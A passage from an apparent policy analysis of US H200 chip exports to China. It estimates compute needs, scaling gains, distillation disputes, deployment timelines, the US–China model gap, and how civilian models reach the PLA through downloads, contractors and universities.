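4. Inference. The developer can serve more people, or let AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, work for longer.

AI developers use a minority of their chips for final training runs. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that developers want to be sure a method works before they use it in a long and costly run.

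More inference can also improve a model's answers. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, perform better when users spend more on running them, as an Epoch AI researcher explained in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

### What matters most to a security service

Inference affects a security service most directly. A police ministry or military unit can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, but it must run the model on its own chips to keep its data secret. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model would fill almost all the memory of 20 H200s, so an agency would need three eight-chip servers to run it comfortably.

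To read ten million 1,000-token documents a day with Kimi K3, the agency would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations a day. About 60 H200s could do this at 40% of their peak speed. Agents would need more chips for the same number of tokens, because memory speed limits how fast chips can generate text. Even so, the work would take only tens or hundreds of chips, which is few enough to smuggle.

Large exports to civilian companies also help the agency by improving the next model it downloads. A better model matters most in direct contests such as cyber operations, and reinforcement learning suits that work because a computer can check whether an attack on test software succeeded. Adapting a model after release costs little compared with training it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in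 computing power. NIST, the US standards agency, had found that model to be the most capable open-weight release so far in cyber operations.

An H200 is probably worth less for running agents than its arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore seem to have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic.

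### How compute turns into capability

Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, a developer with twice the computing power can double the parameters, double the data, or increase both by about 40%. If it divides the compute well, the model's error in predicting text falls as a power of scale:

error = floor + k ÷ computeᵃ

The floor is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k depends on the data and the model's design. The exponent a is small, roughly 0.15 to 0.18 in fits to one well-known set of models from 2022. At 0.18, doubling the compute removes about 12% of the error above the floor. Ten times the compute removes about a third, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of the remainder above the floor.

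Those 2022 models came from a study that changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised using most extra compute to add parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in the 2022 study that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat a model four times its size that had used about as much compute.

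Later researchers found that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using test models that were too small and leaving some parameters out of the count, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI corrected some of the Chinchilla study's fitted numbers, but the rule of equal growth still held.

Developers now often deliberately train models on far more data per parameter than Chinchilla, which had 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has more than 200. This takes more training compute than is needed to reach the same performance, but a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it.

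A model that predicts text better does not necessarily do useful work better. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, allowing for each model's developer and release date. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

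The table applies that result to several increases in compute, including two that estimates of H200 exports imply.

| Increase in training compute | A score of 50% becomes | A score of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more (full export cap, against China's whole stock) | 52% | 91% |
| 2 times | 56% | 92% |
| 3.5 times (full export cap, against the baseline IAPS used) | 61% | 93% |
| 10 times | 69% | 95% |

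These gains assume that a developer puts the whole increase into one model and changes nothing else. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new, so they are weaker evidence of how much reinforcement learning benefits from more compute. Even seemingly modest gains add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 67% of attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99% a step increases that to 82%.

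### A training run on 100,000 H200s

If a Chinese developer put 100,000 H200s to work on one model for 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed, the run would come to:

100,000 chips × 989 trillion operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

No Chinese company has received close to that many licensed H200s. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which the four buildings at Horinger could supply.

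The table compares this run with estimates for existing models. The figures for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and the two Claude models come from Epoch AI, which considers its Doubao-pro estimate fairly precise, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate rough and its Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The figure for Kimi K3 covers only pre-training and is based on an illustrative assumption of 30 trillion training tokens.

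| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026), if it had 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 H200s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 H200s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |

A training run on 100,000 H200s would use about 12 times as much compute as Doubao-pro's, and perhaps 16 times as much as Kimi K3's pre-training. The 10,000 chips that some companies have received would only be enough for another run of Doubao-pro's size, but the companies could do it without interrupting work on their other chips.

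The larger run would be unremarkable by American standards by 2027. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

A large training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some observers suspect that xAI's training methods were less advanced than its rivals'. A Chinese developer that suddenly received 100,000 chips could have the same problem if it had previously lacked the compute for experiments to improve its methods.

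### How far better methods can replace chips

Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed to reach a given score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little more than threefold a year. At that pace, about three months of shared progress helps a developer as much as having 30% more chips. But American developers use the same methods, so this progress does little to help China catch up.

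Efficiency matters most for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between companies. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, got only 2.3 times as much. Some of this efficiency comes from other, larger models, because the measure includes gains from training on their outputs.

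A laboratory with few chips can benefit from a new method only if the method works at small scale. One study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

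The biggest gains came from two changes that save more compute as models grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from an older type of network called an LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was the switch to Chinchilla's proportions. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

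If the pattern continues, a developer with few chips can read about the next big improvement and still gain little from it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the results for modern models are extrapolations.

Chinese researchers have increasingly worked on methods that help at small scale. After the 2022 export controls, they shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computing power, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The timing is consistent with a response to the controls but does not prove that they caused the shift. The paper also found that the best versions adapted by outside developers often match or beat the original release, and that this advantage is largest for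 small models. This research may be more useful to a police bureau or an army unit than a larger frontier model, because it lets them do more with the chips they already have.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years.

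The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. It excludes the cost of training that model, and it doesn't mean that the best available model gets cheaper. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that it also isn't the average price customers pay. Prices can also fall because competition reduces profits, without any saving in chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that competition, better hardware and better algorithms together cut prices five- to tenfold a year, and that algorithms alone accounted for about threefold.

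*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) used another method and found a much slower fall in prices. It tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models, which roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task, which offset the lower price per token.

A Chinese security service would therefore save much less than the headline figure. It cannot download GPT-5.6 Luna, and it benefits only when developers release cheaper open-weight models that run on the chips it has. For a job with a fixed standard, such as transcribing phone calls, the same chips should still do more each year. A cyber unit may use the saving to make longer attempts on harder targets, so its demand for chips could keep rising.

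### Distillation and the dispute over it

A developer can also save compute by training its own model on a rival's answers. To distil an American model, a Chinese company sends it many thousands of questions, records the answers and trains its model to give similar ones. If the company can also obtain the reasoning behind the answers, its model can learn how to work through problems too.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, using premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers and proxy services to get around geographic restrictions.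 They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure also excluded earlier experiments, since it covered only the final training run, as DeepSeek had noted.

Some dates in the accusation against DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't refute the wider charge, but it makes it harder to judge how much the original R1 relied on distillation.

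Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The US agencies agree that it is a legitimate research method, but complain that the companies broke American developers' terms of use and evaded attempts to block them. Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

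In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish companies that extract American models' capabilities, according to CNAS (2026). In a memo the same month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could produce models that appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. If that description is accurate, benchmark scores may overstate how well a distilled model would do on unfamiliar military or police work.

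Distillation saves compute mainly because the American company's chips produce the answers. The Chinese developer still needs a capable model of its own to train on those answers. Training Kimi K3 on ten billion copied tokens, for example, would take 100 H200s less than two days, but pre-training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 10,000 H200s about eight weeks. The developer also needs chips for reinforcement learning and for serving users, and it has to repeat the copying whenever American models improve.

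Moonshot's choices suggest that copying has limits. According to the US agencies, it trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it also relied heavily on larger-scale pre-training, which the Chinese business site Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes as a correction to its earlier approach of distillation plus reinforcement learning. Zhipu instead put more compute into training after the initial run. DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building gigawatt-scale data centres, with several times Horinger's capacity. ByteDance, whose executives have told staff that it does not distil, wants to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

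## How quickly chips become better models

A shipment of chips affects Chinese AI on two timescales. The first is the delay between Washington's decision to sell and the release of a model trained on the chips. The second is how much sooner that model comes out than it would have without them. A long delay postpones this gain but doesn't reduce it.

### From a decision to a new model

The table divides the delay into six stages, starting from President Trump's H200 announcement on 8 December 2025. Most of the figures come from real cases, but a few are plans or researchers' working assumptions.

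| Stage | Fast (weeks) | Slow (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 5 | 22 |
| Delivery | 5 | 15 |
| Installation | 3 | 17 |
| Training | 8 | 13 |
| Refinement | 4 | 14 |
| Release | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 (about 6 months) | 83 (about 19 months) |

The fast figures for the first two stages assume that BIS grants licences as soon as it has written its rule, which took five weeks, and that Nvidia then delivers by mid-February, as it had planned. But BIS took until May to approve some 880,000 chips, even though its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to work faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The next batch may take much longer, since Nvidia has left licensed sales to China out of its latest quarterly forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

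Installation can be quick if the building and its power supply are ready. When Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, with 100,000 Hopper chips, it began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. The whole project took 122 days, close to the four months Cottier and Bye allowed for installing Huawei's chips. Licensed H200s may take longer. James reports that each company's allowance is thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside mainland China. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, those chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them.

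The fast figure for training is about eight weeks, the length of the main run for DeepSeek's V3 model. The slow figure is three months, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses as an illustration. Refinement means further training of a finished model, mostly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days after V3, though it had started work on reasoning earlier. Moonshot took 100 days to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot released the model's weights 11 days after announcing it.

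These stages can overlap, because a company can build a data centre while it waits for a licence. The totals leave out the experiments that developers do before a large training run, which could add months for a company that has never trained at that scale.

On these figures, the H200s that arrived in late August 2026 could have produced a new model in early December at the earliest, or in July 2027 in the slow case. Developers trained the Chinese models released so far on chips they had bought, smuggled or rented earlier, so we can't learn much from those models about the effects of licensed H200 sales.

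### Running a model that already exists

New chips can run an existing model almost as soon as they are switched on. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026. By the end of that month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) was evaluating it on rented H200s and B200s. To set it up, CAISI downloaded the weights, used the recommended settings and checked that the model reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

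Serving existing models skips the last three stages in the table, so the delay from Washington's decision falls to about three months in the fast case and a year in the slow one. Nearly all of that time goes to paperwork, shipping and construction. A Chinese company that receives H200s can serve more users or run more agents long before it has a better model. Serving may also improve later models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that companies with closed models could pull ahead by using feedback from their users directly in reinforcement learning.

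### DeepSeek before and after the H800

Nobody can rerun the past four years without export controls, but a few episodes come close to being experiments. DeepSeek provides two of them.

V3 and R1 ran on Nvidia's H800, as Jin and colleagues note. BIS ended legal sales of that chip to China in October 2023, at least 14 months before DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The training run accounts for only a small part of that time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. With 37 billion parameters active for each token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek spent much of the rest of the time on research and on an earlier model, V2.

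To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to need less communication between chips. V3 consists of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the remaining traffic to run while the chips were calculating. Refining V3 into R1 took even less computing power. DeepSeek later reported that reinforcement learning for R1 and its prototype used 512 H800s for less than two weeks in all.

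DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a small cluster of deliberately weakened chips, but they were American chips that the US government had allowed it to buy.

In the second episode, DeepSeek reportedly had trouble training R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The problems included the limits of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, according to industry reports cited by USCC. DeepSeek's next generation, V4, arrived 15 months after R1. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly twice the gap that one estimate gave for R1.

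Huawei's chips may not explain all of DeepSeek's lag, because the two estimates use different tests and the public accounts of which chips trained V4 are unconfirmed. DeepSeek had also given another reason in its December 2025 report on V3.2, an interim model. It wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that DeepSeek planned to scale up. This is better evidence of a shortage than most, since developers seldom volunteer such an explanation in a technical paper.

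### Other attempts on Huawei chips

In 2025 Huawei reported using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. That works out to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Ascend chips can therefore handle training runs as large as those of leading Chinese developers, though Huawei had the advantage of knowing its own chips and software better than any customer does.

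Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. The model has about 16 billion parameters, so training it was a far smaller job than training a flagship language model. The announcement suggests that a company other than Huawei can complete a full training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it is little help in estimating how long a run on tens of thousands of them would take.

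Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use domestic ones at a higher cost when they have to. Of the stages in the table above, Huawei chips shorten the first two, because they need no American licence, but lengthen the fourth.

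Most heads of Chinese laboratories say they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng's complaint about chip bans is the best known. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research. He gave Chinese companies a 20% chance or less of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap may be "actually widening". Zhipu and Alibaba don't gain much from telling their investors that they are falling behind, though such statements may be partly appeals for money or government help.

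### The gap since 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

In 2023 the leading open-weight models came from America and Europe, so the gap between open and closed models showed little about China. That changed with DeepSeek, whose V3 model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, according to SemiAnalysis. For more recent models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a developer published a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well.

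| Chinese model | Date | Lag behind US models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | about 7 months | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |

On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 on Raschka's scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, in early September. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

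A measurement like this depends heavily on its date. K3.1 Pro fell another 29 days behind in the 29 days after its release because no better Chinese open-weight model appeared. On another index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it was expected to cut the gap between open and closed models to 3 points in October. It was 11 to 12 points behind in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though the index's tests change between versions.

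Trend lines are also an unreliable way to predict the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open models at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models should eventually catch up. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a similar trend line and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks, which was flat at just under five months, had been a better guide.

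### Why the gap does not settle the dispute

A gap of three to eight months looks small beside the difference in compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert, whose post 4o4-ai summarises, is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead. Critics of export controls can take this as a sign that chips matter less than people thought. Supporters can answer that without the controls, Chinese developers might already have matched or overtaken American ones.

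Several things get in the way of choosing between these readings.

**Distillation.** If Chinese developers copy much of their progress, their gap with American models measures how quickly they can copy. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. In autumn 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship for about two months. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes this as proof that Chinese models don't depend on distillation alone. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design and training methods. But the release is only a partial test, because K3.1 Pro is a refinement of K3, which Moonshot had pre-trained before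 the defences tightened. A new flagship trained from scratch would be a better test.

**Compute outside the controls.** Chinese developers also use rented and smuggled chips. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. The gap therefore reflects the controls as Washington has enforced them, and we can't infer from it what tight controls would do. The November rule on remote access may provide the first evidence of that.

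More than a year after the US banned H800 sales to China, DeepSeek was still building its reputation with models trained on H800s it had stockpiled. An export control can take two years or more to affect released models, so the gap between US and Chinese models in early 2025 mostly resulted from the weaker rules of 2022.

**Benchmark choice.** CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 shrinks to two on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of advanced science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI wrote itself, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than the developer's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern, with open models four to six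 months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The kind of task matters too. In cyber skills, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

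**Unreleased models.** Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between the two countries' laboratories is wider than the gap between their released models. The gap between released models matters to a Chinese military unit choosing one to download, but it isn't the right measure of what American agencies might have.

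A company can also be months behind for reasons that have nothing to do with export controls. Amazon can buy any chip that Nvidia sells, yet its Ergo model, the best American open-weight release, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, nearly three times as far as K3.1 Pro had been. Amazon's aims may have been different, however, since it was offering a cheap model.

### Converting compute into time

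A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time extra chips are worth. Suppose better methods let a developer get g times as much out of each chip every year. A developer whose compute stays the same then reaches a given level of performance by waiting for better methods. One that gets r times as much compute can reach that level sooner, and the time it gains is

years gained = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

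where ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation depends heavily on g. Methods shared across the industry have cut the training compute needed for a given score about threefold a year, while the price of running a model that reaches a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. With 3.5 times the compute, the formula gives 1.25 ÷ 1.10 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months, at the first rate, and 1.25 ÷ 2.56 = 0.49 years, or about six months, at the second.

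| Increase in compute | Gain at threefold progress | Gain at 13-fold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (80,000 H200s, against China's whole stock) | 10 days | 4 days |
| 30% (full export cap, against the whole stock) | 3 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 times (full export cap, against the baseline IAPS used) | 14 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 11 months |

The threefold rate is better for training, because the 13-fold figure reflects more than better methods. The choice of baseline matters even more. At the threefold rate, exports at the full cap would gain Chinese companies 14 months measured against about one year's new supply, but only three months measured against everything they can already use.

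The formula is poor at predicting the gap between companies. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with roughly an eighth of the training compute. An eightfold difference should be worth 23 months at threefold progress a year and ten months at 13-fold, but DeepSeek was three months behind. It could learn from methods that others had already proved, and perhaps from their models' answers. The formula is meant to compare the same developer with and without extra chips, since it could copy equally well in both cases. Even in that comparison, a company that makes most of its progress by copying would gain less time from extra chips than the table implies.

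All these figures assume that the new compute goes to developers who can train leading models, and that they concentrate it and use it well. BIS approved 4,000 H200s for the carmaker BYD, which would not help Moonshot train its next model unless Moonshot could rent them. If a company spreads its chips over ten small clusters, uses them to serve customers or leaves them in Hong Kong without power, the gain in training time could be close to zero. The gain could also be larger than the formula suggests, because extra chips allow more experiments, which may speed up the discovery of better methods, and because some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones.

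The gain from a single shipment also fades. If exports raised the compute available in China from 1 unit to 3.5, and China's own supply then doubled to 2, the total would be 4.5 units with the exports and 2 without them. The ratio would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.25, and the gain at threefold progress from 14 months to nine. To stay 14 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a Chinese developer would need shipments that grew as fast as its other supplies. American developers will also be adding compute. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and about 72% of the compute installed since 2022 has gone to the United States, against about 10% to China.

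## How civilian AI models reach the armed forces

A better model from DeepSeek or Alibaba helps the PLA only if a military unit can obtain it and run it on machines the PLA controls. Units can do this in four main ways: download an open-weight model, sign a contract with an AI company, hire a defence contractor to build a civilian model into a larger system, or work with a university. One project can combine several of these. For example, a contractor might, without DeepSeek's knowledge, download its weights, pay a university laboratory to adapt them and deliver the result to a naval base.

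Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers have also been training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026). According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), this technique, called distillation, produces small, specialised models that can run locally, so chip controls do little to stop it.

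### Downloading a model

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, use and change the model's files for free, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

A PLA engineer can download such files on an ordinary computer, copy them to a portable drive and carry the drive to a closed military network. Even Kimi K3 takes up only about 2.8 terabytes. Once installed, the model needs no internet connection and sends nothing to its developer. The engineer can then train it further on classified documents that no outside company may see.

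The PLA therefore doesn't need the developer's help, and the developer has no chance to refuse. For the same reason, a military request for DeepSeek's model is not evidence that the company works with the military. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. To prove that, Washington would have to show that the company dealt with those institutions.

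Sanctions on a developer don't keep its models from the armed forces. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American chips but doesn't limit who can download its models. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that users can also rename a model and build it into other products, which makes the model very hard to trace.

The PLA can download Chinese models only as long as developers keep publishing their weights. Most did as of March 2026, according to Luong, but the House committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the PLA would have to contract with them, which military-civil fusion encourages.

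### Who builds the military systems

A model can't read a radar feed or search a unit's files until somebody connects it to them. To find out who does this work, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that won at least twice.

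| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

State-owned companies won almost two-thirds of the money. Among them, CETC, the radar and electronics conglomerate, won the most contracts, with 90. Companies that report no state ownership won more contracts than either of the other groups, but mostly small ones. The researchers relied on what companies said about themselves, so some of these companies may have undisclosed state ties.

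The top supplier in this group was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and another for a decision-support system. iFlytek, a developer of speech recognition and language models, owned the company until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the new owners. The next two suppliers were PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV. So a contract with an AI company is more likely to involve a specialist in speech, mapping or drones than a leading developer of general-purpose models.

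The Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 contracts between them. Universities with no formal military role also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties rates it as low risk. In each case, the PLA pays for applied work by researchers who can use civilian models as freely as anyone else.

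These contracts cover everything from drones to virtual reality, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts to build tools on DeepSeek's models. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private hardware company cleared for classified projects, won one of the biggest. The company's servers mainly use Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. A PLA unit that buys one of these servers may run a model trained on American chips without owning any.

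### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

In February 2026, CSET published a much broader study of military demand, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). It covers more than 9,000 notices in which the PLA sought AI-related goods and services between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers selected the notices from a larger collection using keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which classified each notice as related to AI or not. The model also translated the notices and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations they relied on against the Chinese text.

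The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly, counting any notice that might involve AI software, hardware that could support it, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. They excluded medical systems. The 9,000 notices therefore include many for cameras, storage and network equipment. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers. The table gives examples of what the PLA wanted.

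| Use | What PLA buyers asked for |
|---|---|
| Command | Forecasts of social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data; a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles |
| Targeting | Software that combines satellite, radar and video data to find and track ships, ground targets and camouflaged soldiers |
| Sensing at sea and in space | Recognition of submarines from sonar; maps of ocean noise and temperature; predictions of satellites' orbits and payloads |
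| Psychological operations | A library for making deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio) from material in at least ten languages; analysis of people's online activity in order to influence them |
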